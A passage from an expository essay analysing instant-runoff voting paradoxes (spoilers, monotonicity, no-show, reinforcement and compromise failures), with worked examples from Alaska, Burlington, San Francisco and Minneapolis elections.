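Real candidates are never exact clones, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to them. Delemazure measures how close two candidates are to being clones by the share of voters who do not rank them next to each other. With four or more candidates, removing one of the two can change the result however small this share is, unless it is zero. In the original four-candidate example, 80 of the 100 voters rank Reed and Stone next to each other, and Stone is still a spoiler. With three candidates, a weaker version of the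 guarantee holds if the share is small enough. In rankings from Scottish local elections, figure skating contests and group deliberations, Delemazure found that the closer two candidates were to being clones, the less often removing one changed the winner.

The guarantee also no longer applies when a ballot lists only one of the two clones. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) requires that no voter rank an outsider as tied with a clone, and a voter who lists one clone and nobody else leaves the other tied with all the remaining candidates. Ballots that rank a single candidate are common. Stewart's *A Quick Look at the First Ranked Ballots from Alaska* (2026) found that they made up 52.2 percent of the first batch of ballot records from Alaska's 2026 Senate race.

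### Two Dan Sullivans

Two candidates in that race were named Dan Sullivan, but they had mostly different supporters. Dan S. Sullivan was the Republican senator, and Dan J. Sullivan was a retired teacher from Petersburg. Their main opponent was Peltola. State officials listed the teacher as Daniel J. Sullivan Jr. with no party, which one official said was meant to limit confusion, according to an Associated Press story on CKPG Today.

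The New York Times reported that Democrats had recruited the teacher to draw votes from the senator. Hutchinson (2026) treats this as established in the FairVote article *Did the "second Dan Sullivan" affect Alaska's U.S. Senate election?* The teacher, Peltola and the Democratic Senate campaign committee deny the allegations, and state and federal investigations are continuing, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *Alaska Division of Elections certifies 2026 election results* (2026).

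In the certified result, Peltola had 144,486 votes, the senator 131,965 and the teacher 4,765 (Gooding, 2026, *Mary Peltola's Alaska senate election result Is certified*). Peltola had 50.14 percent of first preferences, roughly 400 votes more than half, so on the ballots cast she would have kept her majority if any loser had been removed. Even if she had fallen just short of half, the teacher could not have been a spoiler, because he and the other minor candidates together had fewer than 12,000 votes, far behind the senator.

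FairVote's figures hold up well despite its stake in IRV. Hutchinson's totals, published four days before certification, differ from the official ones by fewer than 100 votes for each of the three candidates. Hutchinson reports from the cast vote record that 34 percent of the teacher's voters ranked Peltola above the senator, 23 percent ranked the senator above Peltola, and 43 percent ranked neither. (The article's opening paragraph garbles the 23 percent figure, but its table is clear.) Stewart, working from an incomplete file, also found that the teacher's voters leaned toward Peltola. Among those who ranked a second candidate, 42 percent chose her and 24 percent the senator.

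### What the ballots miss when voters confuse names

The spoiler test assumes that voters marked the candidates they meant to mark. Suppose a voter wants to reelect the senator but marks the teacher by mistake and ranks nobody else. If we remove the teacher, this ballot counts for no one, but if the teacher had never run, it would have counted for the senator.

Stewart counted the people who ranked the teacher first and the senator second, and estimates from this that about 0.53 percent of the senator's supporters may have ranked the teacher first by mistake. Applied to the certified total, that is about 700 votes. The estimate may be too high, because some of those voters may have intended that ranking, or too low, because it leaves out anyone who marked the teacher by mistake and ranked nobody else.

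Hutchinson argues that a voter who was unsure which Sullivan was the senator could rank both, and the vote would eventually reach the senator. That doesn't help people who confidently mark the wrong name. Hutchinson also concludes that Alaskans "knew what they were doing," partly because 75 percent of the teacher's voters who preferred the senator to Peltola had ranked a Republican first for governor. Confused supporters of the senator would probably also have ranked a Republican first.

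The Justice Department sued over the possible confusion, and a federal judge dismissed the case on November 1. Gooding reports that the department later dropped its attempt to block certification, saying the investigation it wanted was no longer possible because officials had already counted the ballots and mixed them together.

The question matters less in this election because Peltola won a majority. Even if all 4,765 of the teacher's voters had meant to vote for the senator, the senator would have had 136,730 votes and Peltola would still have won. Confusion could have changed the winner only if the senator had also lost thousands of votes in other ways, for example because people ranked both Sullivans first, which invalidates the ballot.

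Five days after the election, with tens of thousands of ballots still uncounted, Peltola led the senator by 637 first preferences and the teacher had 3,600, according to Newsweek's *Ranked-choice twist* (2026). Neither leader had a majority. If the final count had looked like that, mistaken votes for the teacher could have decided the seat, and the spoiler test would still have shown no spoiler.

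## When more support makes a candidate lose

In the invented town, Adams won with 40 first preferences to Clark's 31 and Baker's 29. Suppose the three voters who ranked Clark, Adams, Baker had decided before the election that they liked Adams best. Adams would have 43 votes, Baker 29 and Clark 28, so IRV would eliminate Clark instead of Baker. Of Clark's 28 ballots, 22 would transfer to Baker and none to Adams. Baker would then win 51 to 43, so the three extra first preferences would make Adams lose.

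*Closeness Matters* (Miller, 2012) defines both kinds of monotonicity failure by comparing two sets of ballots that differ only in where some voters rank one candidate. In the first kind, the winner moves up on some ballots and loses as a result. In the second, a losing candidate moves down on some ballots and wins as a result.

Any pair of profiles like this contains one failure of each kind. The town's actual ballots have an upward failure, because Adams would lose if three of Clark's voters ranked Adams first. The altered ballots have a downward failure, because Adams would win if those three voters ranked Clark first again. Miller traces the discovery of such failures to a 1973 proof that runoff rules can produce them.

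### Upward failure: the first candidate out needs more than a quarter

As in the spoiler test, W is the winner, R is the runner-up and E is the candidate eliminated first. They have w, r and e first preferences, and n is the number of ballots.

Moving W up can change the winner only by changing who is eliminated first. Taking first preferences from E doesn't change who is eliminated first, because E was already last. Moving W from third place to second doesn't change any first preferences. So W must take enough first preferences from R to drop R below E.

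That requires R to lose more than r − e votes. But W must gain fewer than n/2 − w, because with half the votes or more W can't lose. Both are possible only if

r − e < n/2 − w.

Since w + r = n − e, this simplifies to e > n/4, so the candidate eliminated first must have more than a quarter of the ballots.

E must also beat W in the new final. Ranking W higher can't help E, so E must already beat W head-to-head on the original ballots.

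Miller proves that when every voter ranks all three candidates, these two conditions are also sufficient. Suppose the R voters who rank W second switch to W first. They already prefer W to E, so E's lead over W doesn't change. If this puts R in last place, E beats W in the final. If not, some of R's other supporters must switch to W too, and everyone left with R ranks E second. R then has just under e votes, all of which go to E. That gives E almost 2e votes, which is more than half of n.

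A center squeeze can happen without an upward failure. In the earlier example on a line, Reed had 42 votes, Lee 40 and Moss 18. To put Lee below Moss, Reed would have to take at least 23 of Lee's votes, which would give Reed a majority.

### Downward failure: the winner needs less than a third

R is the only loser who could gain by being ranked lower, since E would still be eliminated first with fewer votes. R lost the final to W, so R needs to face E instead. Some of R's supporters must then rank E first, so that W comes last and is eliminated.

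Suppose d of them do so. E then has e + d votes and R has r − d, and both totals must exceed w. So d must be more than w − e and less than r − w, which is possible only if 2w < r + e. Since r + e = n − w, the winner must have less than a third of first preferences (w < n/3).

R must then beat E. Each ballot that moves from R to E cuts R's head-to-head lead over E by two votes, so d must also be less than half of that lead.

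For complete ballots, Miller's exact conditions are:

- W has fewer than n/3 first preferences.
- More than w − e ballots rank R, E, W. Only on these ballots can moving R down put E first.
- Fewer than n/2 − w ballots rank W, E, R. Otherwise E would beat R after W's elimination.

R has less than half of the first preferences and W less than a third, so E must have more than a sixth. (This inequality is reversed in Miller's text.) E can therefore have a smaller share of first preferences than in an upward failure.

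### How the failures relate to head-to-head results

With three candidates, an upward failure requires E to beat W, so either E is the Condorcet winner or there is a cycle. A downward failure requires R to beat E, so either W is the Condorcet winner or there is a cycle. Both can therefore occur together only in a cycle, and Miller gives an example with 100 voters.

| Ranking | Ballots |
|---|---|
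| R, E, W | 38 |
| W, R, E | 32 |
| E, W, R | 30 |

IRV eliminates E, and W beats R 62 to 38. If nine of R's supporters put W first, IRV eliminates R, and W loses to E. If three of R's supporters put E first instead, IRV eliminates W, and R beats E.

Morton (2025), in *The Australian Vote*, independently reaches the same thresholds and links to cycles. He also lets voters who change their first choice rearrange the rest of their ballot, so a downward failure no longer requires enough R, E, W ballots. His definition of a downward failure therefore covers somewhat more elections than Miller's.

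If all voters rank the candidates by distance along a line, Miller shows, an upward failure exists exactly when the center candidate goes out first with more than a quarter of first preferences. A downward failure is impossible, whichever candidate is in the center:

- If W is in the center, no R supporter ranks E second, so moving R down never puts E first.
- If R is in the center, all of E's ballots go to R, and R wins the original final.
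- If E is in the center, all of W's ballots go to E after W's elimination. E also has at least w votes by then, so R can win only if w is less than n/4. But then E has even fewer votes than W, and R already has a majority.

These results assume complete ballots. The quarter and third thresholds still hold when voters leave candidates off, because they depend only on first preferences, but the other conditions may no longer guarantee a failure. Suppose 37 voters list only W, 28 list only E, 24 list only R, and 11 rank R, E, W. E is eliminated, and W beats R 37 to 35. E has more than a quarter of the ballots and would beat W head-to-head, 39 to 37. But W would have to take eight votes from R for R to be eliminated instead of E, and W would then beat E by at least 45 to 39. To test real ballots for a failure, we therefore have to move the votes and count again.

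### Burlington, Vermont, 2009

Burlington held its second IRV election for mayor in March 2009. The main candidates were the incumbent, Bob Kiss, of the left-wing Progressive Party; Andy Montroll, a Democrat; and Kurt Wright, a Republican. Graham-Squire and McCune report the following ballots after an independent, a Green and the write-ins were eliminated.

| Ranking | Ballots |
|---|---|
| Kiss, Montroll, Wright | 2,043 |
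| Kiss, Wright, Montroll | 371 |
| Kiss only | 568 |
| Montroll, Kiss, Wright | 1,332 |
| Montroll, Wright, Kiss | 767 |
| Montroll only | 455 |
| Wright, Kiss, Montroll | 495 |
| Wright, Montroll, Kiss | 1,513 |
| Wright only | 1,289 |

Wright had 3,297 first preferences, Kiss 2,982 and Montroll 2,554. IRV eliminated Montroll, and Kiss beat Wright 4,314 to 4,064. The official margin was 252 instead of 250 because of small differences in ballot processing.

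| Pair | For the first | For the second | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montroll against Kiss | 4,067 | 3,477 | 1,289 |
| Montroll against Wright | 4,597 | 3,668 | 568 |
| Kiss against Wright | 4,314 | 4,064 | 455 |

Montroll was the Condorcet winner. Wright led on first preferences but lost to both rivals head to head. Montroll also had 28.9 percent of first preferences, above the quarter that an upward failure requires.

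Kiss would have needed to take at least 744 votes from Wright to put Wright behind Montroll. Graham-Squire and McCune use 750, made up of 450 voters who listed only Wright and 300 who ranked Wright first and Kiss second. With those votes, Kiss has 3,732 first preferences, Montroll 2,554 and Wright 2,547, so IRV eliminates Wright. Of his remaining ballots, 1,513 go to Montroll and 195 to Kiss, and Montroll wins 4,067 to 3,927.

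Whether Kiss loses depends on which of Wright's supporters switch to him. If the 744 had been a cross-section of those supporters, about 340 would have preferred Montroll to Kiss. Their switch would have hurt Montroll in the final, and Kiss would have won by roughly 4,110 to 3,730. For Kiss to lose, most of the switchers must be voters who ranked him second or ranked only Wright. It's reasonable to expect Kiss to win over more voters who ranked him second than voters who ranked him last, but only 495 people ranked Wright, Kiss, Montroll, so at least 249 others would have had to switch too.

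### The repeal and the return

Burlington voted to repeal IRV in March 2010 by 3,972 to 3,669 (Briggs, 2010, *Instant runoff rejected*). Miller attributes the repeal to the controversy that began when local activists found the monotonicity failure in the ballots. Local reporting points mostly to other causes. According to *IRV Repeal Signed Into Law*, from the weekly newspaper Seven Days, people complained after the election that IRV had robbed Wright, who had led the early rounds. Wright helped put the repeal on the ballot. The repeal campaign seemed to be stagnating until news broke the fall before the vote that Burlington Telecom, the city's telecommunications company, was in financial trouble. Seven Days reported that many people saw the vote as a referendum on Kiss and his handling of the company.

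The ward results fit this account. Two conservative wards in the New North End, where Wright was strong, voted for repeal by 2,209 to 1,043. Each of the other five wards voted to keep IRV, by a combined 2,626 to 1,763. Monotonicity did play some part in the campaign, since one of its listed arguments was that IRV could produce "perverse outcomes or voting paradoxes."

The new rule, which required a separate runoff between the top two candidates if nobody reached 40 percent, was a poor remedy for both the Condorcet and monotonicity failures. With the 2009 first preferences, Wright and Kiss would have advanced to that runoff and Montroll would still have been eliminated. Miller observes that this system "has the same problem but hides it better," because voters mark only one name in the first round, which leaves no rankings to check.

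Burlington later brought IRV back. In March 2021, voters approved it for city council elections by 8,914 to 4,918, and in 2023 they extended it to the mayor's race, starting in March 2024.

### San Francisco District 7, 2020

In November 2020, seven candidates ran for the District 7 seat on San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city council. RCVis' *General for San Francisco Board of Supervisors District 7* (2021), which charts the city's results round by round, shows that Myrna Melgar was behind Vilaska Nguyen until the fourth round. She overtook him when Emily Murase was eliminated, gaining 1,961 votes from Murase's ballots to Nguyen's 1,070. Graham-Squire and McCune give the ballots for the last three candidates.

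| Ranking | Ballots |
|---|---|
| Engardio, Melgar, Nguyen | 5,237 |
| Engardio, Nguyen, Melgar | 3,316 |
| Engardio only | 5,566 |
| Melgar, Engardio, Nguyen | 4,050 |
| Melgar, Nguyen, Engardio | 5,708 |
| Melgar only | 1,894 |
| Nguyen, Engardio, Melgar | 2,251 |
| Nguyen, Melgar, Engardio | 6,909 |
| Nguyen only | 1,695 |

Joel Engardio had 14,119 votes, Melgar 11,652 and Nguyen 10,855. IRV eliminated Nguyen, and Melgar beat Engardio 18,561 to 16,370. Melgar would also have beaten Nguyen head-to-head, 16,889 to 14,171, so IRV elected the Condorcet winner.

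Melgar had 31.8 percent of the votes, less than a third, so a downward failure was possible. For Engardio to win, some of the 3,316 voters who ranked Engardio, Nguyen, Melgar in that order had to put Nguyen first instead. Nguyen trailed Melgar by 797 votes, so at least 798 ballots had to move for Nguyen to pass her. Engardio would then face Nguyen in the final. On the original ballots, Engardio led Nguyen 18,169 to 16,563, a margin of 1,606 votes. Moving 803 ballots would erase that lead, so at most 802 could move.

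| Ballots moved from Engardio to Nguyen | Winner |
|---|---|
| 0 to 796 | Melgar |
| 797 | Melgar and Nguyen tie for last place |
| 798 to 802 | Engardio |
| 803 | Engardio and Nguyen tie in the final |
| 804 to 2,466 | Nguyen |
| 2,467 | Melgar and Engardio tie for last place |
| 2,468 to 3,316 | Melgar |

Graham-Squire and McCune move 800 ballots, which gives Engardio the seat by 17,369 votes to 17,363.

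The paradox exists, but it occurs only if the number of changed ballots is one of five values. If five of the 4,050 voters who ranked Melgar first, Engardio second and Nguyen third had swapped their second and third choices, Engardio's lead over Nguyen would have been 1,596, and no number of changed ballots would have produced the paradox. A few misread ballots could therefore determine whether the paradox exists.

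Burlington's failure is much more robust. With the most favorable choice of which Wright supporters switch to Kiss, Kiss loses if anywhere from 744 to 1,084 of them switch. Removing the failure by swapping second and third choices would have required 295 of the 1,513 voters who ranked Wright, Montroll, Kiss to rank Kiss second and Montroll third. A yes-or-no test counts both elections equally, although the other failure depends on only a few ballots.

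### Does it matter?

FairVote's *Monotonicity and IRV* calls the monotonicity criterion "of little import." Anthony Gierzynski, a University of Vermont political scientist, called the Burlington outcome "perverse," and FairVote replied with *In Defense of IRV*.

The people arguing over Burlington had interests in the result. Gierzynski, Hamilton and Smith (2009) published the original analysis of the ballots. Gierzynski had run for the legislature as a Democrat in 2002 and lost to Kiss, and Smith campaigns for range voting, in which voters give each candidate a score. Bouricius (2009), who had served in the legislature as a member of Kiss's party, answered them for FairVote in *Response to Faulty Analysis of Burlington IRV Election*. He accepts their arithmetic, which shows that a shift of just over a quarter of Wright's first-round supporters to Kiss would have elected Montroll, but he says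 that no failure took place because the shift never happened.

#### FairVote's arguments

FairVote points out that extra votes alone never hurt a candidate. The harm comes from a rival losing votes, which changes who the candidate faces in the final round. If the 750 Wright voters had stayed home instead of switching to Kiss, Montroll would have beaten Kiss by even more, 4,067 to 3,177. A candidate can therefore safely turn out supporters who would not otherwise have voted. But persuading a rival's supporters also takes votes from the rival, and this can make the candidate lose.

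FairVote also said there was no evidence of the problem playing a role in any real IRV election. Northern Ireland's chief electoral officer reported much the same after 22 years of the single transferable vote there. Miller replies that we should expect officials not to notice any failures, since finding one requires working out who would have won if some voters had ranked the candidates differently. Analysts have since found upward failures in Alaska's August 2022 election and in Minneapolis's Ward 2 election, which also had a downward failure.

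FairVote's argument about strategy is stronger. To exploit a failure, voters need to know how others will rank the candidates and act in the right numbers. In San Francisco, between 804 and 2,466 Engardio supporters would have had to move. Graham-Squire and McCune conclude that such paradoxes "become offensive only in hindsight." FairVote adds that the attempt could backfire, but whether it does depends on the voters. The Engardio supporters who moved in San Francisco would have elected Nguyen, whom they preferred to Melgar.

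FairVote considers monotonicity less important than a guarantee that ranking a second choice never hurts a voter's first choice, because voters who fear such harm may rank only one candidate. Whether that guarantee is worth an occasional monotonicity failure is a value judgment that can't be settled with ballot data.

#### Which result was wrong?

Gierzynski and colleagues argue that IRV must have picked the wrong winner in the real Burlington election, the altered one, or both. Kiss won the real election but lost the altered one to Montroll, even though he had more support in it. If Kiss deserved to win the real election, he also deserved to win the altered one. This is a strong argument, but it doesn't show which result was wrong.

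When there is no cycle, head-to-head results suggest whether the real or the altered ballots gave the bad result. The real result was the bad one in Burlington, where the altered ballots would have elected the Condorcet winner. In San Francisco, the altered ballots would have replaced a good result by electing someone whom more voters ranked below Melgar than above her.

Marron (2010), in *The Feud over the 2009 Burlington Mayoral Election*, proposed a different way to separate serious failures from harmless ones. He called a failure material if a losing candidate could have won by being ranked lower, and immaterial if the winner could have lost by being ranked higher. Burlington's was immaterial, and Marron thought a material one would be much more troubling. San Francisco's is material under his definition, yet more voters had reason to complain about the Burlington result. Marron's terms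 identify who could have gained from insincere voting, not who should have won.

Rob Richie, then FairVote's executive director, wrote in reply to Marron that counting upward failures is just another way of saying that the Condorcet winner lost. This is nearly right when there are three candidates and no cycle. Every upward failure is then also a Condorcet failure, but a Condorcet winner with less than a quarter of first preferences can lose without an upward failure.

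Morton defends IRV by arguing that monotonicity failures are rare and indicate that an election is close to a cycle, where any rule's choice is debatable. He proves that whenever IRV rejects a Condorcet winner, changing some voters' rankings can create a cycle without altering any round of the IRV count. But his theorem doesn't limit how many voters must change. Burlington was not very close to a cycle, since creating one would require changing the ballots of 465 of the 2,043 people who ranked Kiss, Montroll and Wright in that order, or 23 percent.

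#### Can a hypothetical election harm anyone?

The 750 voters in the Burlington example have little to complain about. The 300 who ranked Wright, Kiss, Montroll got their second choice, and would have got their last choice if all 750 had switched to Kiss. The other 450 recorded no preference between Kiss and Montroll. Voters who preferred Montroll to Kiss do have a grievance, but the Condorcet failure already accounts for it, so treating the upward failure as a second injury to them would count the same harm twice.

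The stronger concern is that a real gain in support could make a candidate lose without anyone knowing. Miller imagines a candidate who is ahead in the final days, runs a persuasive last campaign, and loses because of the voters it won over. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025) argues that ordinary events such as endorsements, debates and scandals are more likely to trigger a paradox than strategic voting is. How much this matters depends on how often three candidates are close enough for it to happen.

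In Germany's 2005 federal election, one Dresden district voted after the rest of the country, and supporters of the center-right CDU could work out that too many votes for their party would cost it a seat. Some voted for an allied party instead, and the CDU gained a seat. The Federal Constitutional Court later ruled that a seat-allocation rule with this effect violated voters' right to equal and direct suffrage. German seat allocation works very differently from IRV, and these voters knew about the effect in advance.

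Under IRV, a recount could reveal this problem. In Miller's example, officials first report that a Progressive has 45 percent of first preferences, a Republican 28 and a Democrat 27, and the Progressive beats the Republican in the final round. The recount then finds that 2 percent of all ballots were counted for the Republican but belong to the Progressive. The Republican drops to 26 percent and is eliminated first, the Democrat wins the new final round, and officials have to tell the Progressive that he lost because the recount gave him more votes.

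## When voters gain by staying home, ranking fewer candidates or ranking insincerely

In August 2022, 34,049 Alaskans ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola last, and Peltola won. If 5,400 of them had stayed home, their second choice, Begich, would have won instead. Graham-Squire and McCune describe this no-show failure as the first documented in an American IRV election.

### How 5,400 absent voters would have elected Begich

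| | All ballots | Without the 5,400 |
|---|---|---|
| Peltola, first preferences | 75,799 | 75,799 |
| Palin, first preferences | 58,973 | 53,573 |
| Begich, first preferences | 53,810 | 53,810 |
| Out first | Begich | Palin |
| Final round | Peltola 91,266, Palin 86,026 | Begich 82,459, Peltola 79,451 |

Without the 5,400 Palin ballots, Palin is 237 votes behind Begich and is eliminated. Of her remaining ballots, 28,649 go to Begich, 3,652 go to Peltola and 21,272 list nobody else. Begich then beats Peltola by 3,008 votes.

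Each absent voter cuts both Palin's lead over Begich and Begich's head-to-head lead over Peltola by one vote. Those leads were 5,163 and 8,408, so the failure occurs only if between 5,164 and 8,407 voters stay home. Begich still goes out first if fewer do, and if more do, he reaches the final but no longer beats Peltola.

The same reasoning gives a test for any three-candidate race. As before, W is the winner, R the runner-up and E the candidate eliminated first, with w, r and e first preferences out of n ballots. Only voters who rank R, E, W can gain by staying home. If enough of them do, R drops to last place and E faces W in the final round. Staying home can help them only if R's first-round lead over E is smaller than E's head-to-head lead over W.

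Burlington's 2009 ballots do not meet this condition, even though they have an upward monotonicity failure. Wright led Montroll by 743 first preferences, so 744 voters who ranked Wright, Montroll, Kiss would have had to stay home for Montroll to reach the final. But Montroll's head-to-head lead over Kiss was only 590, so without those voters Montroll would have lost the final to Kiss, 3,477 to 3,323.

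The test also shows how strong E must be:

- E's lead over W can be at most e + r − w, when all of R's supporters prefer E to W. This must exceed r − e, so w < 2e.
- W beat R in the final with at most w + e votes, so r < w + e < 3e.
- Adding the three totals gives n < 6e.

E therefore needs more than a sixth of first preferences, whereas an upward failure requires more than a quarter. E must also beat W head-to-head, so a no-show failure with three candidates can occur only if there is a Condorcet failure or a cycle.

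More candidates create more chances to change the order of elimination. Mohsin (2026), in *The No-show Paradox in Single Transferable Vote under One-dimensional Preferences*, simulated voters and candidates on a left-right line and found no-show failures in up to 95 percent of elections with nine candidates. Typically, supporters of the candidate at one end stay home, so their favorite is eliminated early. That candidate's remaining votes transfer to the neighboring candidate, who then outlasts a centrist and wins. The highest rates come from models that give all nine candidates an equal chance of being a voter's favorite, which makes all of them serious contenders, as happens in few real elections.

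### Ranking fewer candidates

Truncation means leaving lower choices off a ballot. With three candidates, it can't help the voter. If the 5,400 Alaskans had listed only Palin, she would still have had 58,973 first preferences and Begich would still have been eliminated first. A missing second choice matters only after the first choice has been eliminated, and then it only denies the second choice a vote in the final round against the voter's last choice.

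Voters can gain by ranking fewer candidates (truncation) when four or more are running. Suppose a minor candidate named Doe had also run in Alaska, and the 5,400 voters had ranked Doe, Palin, Begich, Peltola. Doe is eliminated first, their ballots move to Palin and put her ahead of Begich, and Peltola wins as before. If they had ranked only Doe, their ballots would have been exhausted after the first round, with the same effect as staying home for the rest of the count. Palin would have been eliminated next, and Begich would have won.

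This is compatible with IRV's guarantee that ranking a lower choice never hurts a higher one. Ranking Palin hurt Begich, whom these voters ranked below her, but did not hurt Doe.

### Adding voters who rank a candidate last

We can also look for failures by adding ballots. McCune and Wilson (2024), in *The Negative Participation Paradox in Three-Candidate Instant Runoff Elections*, ask whether a losing candidate could have won if more people had voted and ranked that candidate last. Conversely, new voters who rank a candidate first can't make that candidate lose under IRV. Their ballots stay with the candidate throughout and add nothing to any rival, so the rivals are eliminated in the same order as before.

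Their main example is the 2023 race for Minneapolis City Council in Ward 8. After the weakest candidate was eliminated, Soren Stevenson had 3,640 votes, Andrea Jenkins 3,591 and Terry White 668. IRV then eliminated White, and Jenkins beat Stevenson 3,894 to 3,856. If 3,000 more people had voted, ranking White first, Jenkins second and Stevenson third, White would have had 3,668 votes. Jenkins would have been eliminated instead, and Stevenson would have beaten White 5,070 to 4,680. By turning out, those voters would have elected their last choice instead of their second. The same would happen with any number of these extra voters from 2,924 to 3,389.

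In the enlarged election, the 3,000 would have done better by staying home. Every negative participation failure is therefore a no-show failure in a hypothetical larger election.

McCune and Wilson prove that this can happen only when the IRV winner trailed on first preferences. They found it in 12 of 361 real elections (3.3 percent), but the winner had trailed in only 26 of those elections, so it occurred in 46 percent of the elections where it was possible. They conclude that IRV's ability to elect someone other than the first-round leader comes with this drawback.

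That drawback looks small in Ward 8. The example needs more than four times as many new White supporters as White had votes, and McCune and Wilson say such people probably do not exist. A no-show test instead removes ballots that real voters cast. A failure can also depend on adding an exact number of ballots. In a 2021 by-election in Scotland's Aird ward, it occurs only if exactly 266 voters join.

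### Winning both parts and losing the whole

Instant-runoff voting can also produce a reinforcement failure, in which a candidate wins among one part of the voters and among all the others, but loses in a single count of the same ballots. McCune and Wilson (2025), in *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox*, found such a split in Alaska's August 2022 election. One part consists of 12 of the 40 state House districts plus the overseas ballots.

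| | Begich | Palin | Peltola | Final round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 districts and overseas | 12,453 | 17,647 | 12,437 | Begich 20,348, Palin 18,477 |
| Other 28 districts | 41,357 | 41,327 | 63,362 | Begich 65,929, Peltola 65,905 |

Begich wins both parts but loses the state. This can happen only if the two parts eliminate different candidates first, and here the first part eliminates Peltola and the second eliminates Palin. If both parts eliminated the same candidate first, their final rounds would add up to the statewide final, with the same winner. The Alaska split depends on small margins. Begich survives the first round by 16 votes in one part and by 30 in the other, and he wins the final in the second part by 24.

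With three candidates and complete ballots, McCune and Wilson give exact conditions for a split to exist. In words, and ignoring a vote or two of rounding, R can win both parts if and only if:

- R's first preferences plus the ballots ranking E, R, W outnumber W's first preferences.
- Fewer than half of the ballots rank R last.

E can win both parts if and only if:

- E has more than a quarter of first preferences.
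- E's first preferences plus the ballots ranking R, E, W outnumber W's first preferences.
- E's first preferences plus the ballots ranking W, E, R outnumber R's first preferences.
- Fewer than half of the ballots rank E last.

No split exists if the winner has a majority of first preferences, because the winner would then have a majority in at least one part.

In a model that treats every possible set of totals for the six rankings as equally likely, 24.9 percent of elections meet these conditions. The rate is 16.6 percent when voters and candidates fall at random around the center of a line. Among 416 real elections, each reduced to its last three candidates, 103 have such a split, which is 24.8 percent of the total and 37.6 percent of those without a first-round majority.

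These rates are high because the researchers can divide the voters however they like. Earlier studies generated two separate electorates and combined them, and in one of those studies the failure occurred only about 0.02 percent of the time. When McCune and Wilson kept each precinct whole, they found a split that produced the failure in just 9 of 304 elections.

An arbitrary split is also poor evidence that the wrong candidate won. In Ward 7 in Minneapolis in 2023, the IRV winner, Cashman, led on first preferences and beat both rivals head-to-head, but the ballots can still be split so that the runner-up wins both parts. The loser has a better complaint when the division is a natural one. In Oakland's 2022 school board race, Nick Resnick won the two northernmost precincts combined and also won the rest of the district, but he lost the seat.

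Because reinforcement failures can occur, however rarely, officials can't work out an IRV winner from the winner in each precinct and have to bring the rankings together in one place. The mathematician H. Peyton Young proved that essentially the only reasonable rules free of the failure are those that award points by rank, such as ordinary single-choice voting.

### Compromise votes

The Palin supporters who could have gained by staying home would have done better to rank Begich first. Ranking a less-liked candidate first to stop a worse one is a compromise vote. Each switch would have taken a vote from Palin and given one to Begich, so 2,582 switches would have been enough to elect him, half the number who would have had to stay home. Any larger number of switches would also have worked. If all 34,049 had switched, Begich would still have beaten Peltola 87,859 to 79,451, because his head-to-head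 lead doesn't depend on whether they rank him first or second.

The same is true of every no-show failure. A candidate who would win if a group stayed home still wins if the group votes and ranks that candidate first, for the reason given above. So a group never gains anything by staying home that it couldn't gain with a compromise vote.

In single-choice elections, voters whose favorite is too weak to win gain by voting for a compromise candidate instead. Under IRV, they lose nothing by ranking a weak favorite first, because that candidate is eliminated early and the ballot passes to their next choice. Sincere ranking can hurt them when their favorite is strong enough to eliminate the compromise candidate but too weak to win the final round, as Palin was.

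Andrew Eggers and Tobias Nowacki calculated how much each voter could expect to gain by voting insincerely, using preferences from 160 election surveys with about 220,000 respondents. The average gain was about five times higher under single-choice voting than under IRV, even when voters could predict the result fairly precisely. With less precise predictions, the gap was wider. They summarize the work in *How much of an incentive to vote strategically is there* on the Journal of Politics blog.

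But when voters could predict the result precisely and everyone else voted sincerely, a larger share of voters could gain by voting insincerely under IRV than under single-choice voting, though each gained less. *The Probability of Casting a Pivotal Vote in an Instant Runoff Voting Election* reports that one vote is about equally likely to be decisive under the two systems, and suggests that they may therefore offer similar opportunities for strategy. This does not contradict Eggers and Nowacki, because a vote can be decisive without giving the voter any reason to be insincere.

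### Can voters exploit these failures?

Graham-Squire and McCune doubt that IRV's other failures are any more "actionable" for voters than monotonicity failures. Their doubt is convincing for staying home. In Alaska, staying home worked only if between 5,164 and 8,407 voters did it, a range 1.7 percent of the electorate wide. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls* lists 14 polls of New York City's 2021 and 2025 mayoral primaries, all with reported margins of error larger than that.

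Mohsin replies that voters may not need exact information. In simulated elections with five evenly spaced candidates, three voters whose first choice was the second candidate from the left and whose second choice was the one on the far left got a better result by staying home 14.1 percent of the time and a worse one 1.2 percent of the time. But these electorates were so small that one such voter's absence changed the winner about 6 percent of the time. In an electorate of Alaska's size, a person deciding alone has almost no chance of changing the result.

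Some compromise votes require much less foresight. In the last days before New York's 2021 Democratic mayoral primary, a Data for Progress poll found Eric Adams on 38 percent with three candidates left, and Kathryn Garcia and Maya Wiley tied on 31. It had Adams beating Wiley 54 to 46 but losing to Garcia 52 to 48. The pollsters couldn't tell which of the two women would be eliminated next. Even so, a Wiley supporter who wanted to stop Adams had a reason to rank Garcia first, because Garcia seemed more likely to beat him. Garcia reached the final round without that help and lost by 0.8 points.

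In a 2008 race in Pierce County, Washington, a compromise would have worked only if enough voters, but not too many, had joined in.

Graham-Squire and McCune accept that Alaska was an exception, since Palin's supporters could probably have predicted that she would lose to Peltola. By the November 2022 rerun, her supporters also had the August result, which was better evidence than any poll. Yet Begich's share of the two Republicans' combined first preferences was about 48 percent both times, so Palin's supporters did not switch to him in noticeable numbers.

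This is good evidence that voters don't readily compromise under IRV, though it comes from one state and one pair of elections. Voters who switched in opposite directions could cancel out in the totals. Compromising would probably have failed in November, when Peltola was the Condorcet winner, but Palin's supporters could not have been sure of that in advance.

### Failures that nobody plans

Voters can trigger a failure without intending to. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* argues that ordinary campaigning is more likely to do this than strategy, and that it may already have happened in Alaska. Suppose that a week before the election, 6,000 of the people who voted only for Palin had planned to rank Peltola first and Palin second. If they had voted that way, Palin would have been eliminated first and Begich would have beaten Peltola 87,859 to 85,451.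 In that case, Peltola won because she lost 6,000 supporters in the final week. Nobody has evidence that this happened, but nobody can rule it out, because the ballots record only what voters thought when they cast them.

Begich would also have won if turnout among Palin's supporters had been anywhere from 9 to 27 percent lower, with the drop spread evenly across everyone who ranked her first, and nobody else had changed their behavior. That range is much wider than the one for deliberate abstention, because many of the missing voters would have listed only Palin, so their absence would not have reduced Begich's vote against Peltola. A successful drive to get Palin's supporters to the polls could therefore have lost Republicans the seat.

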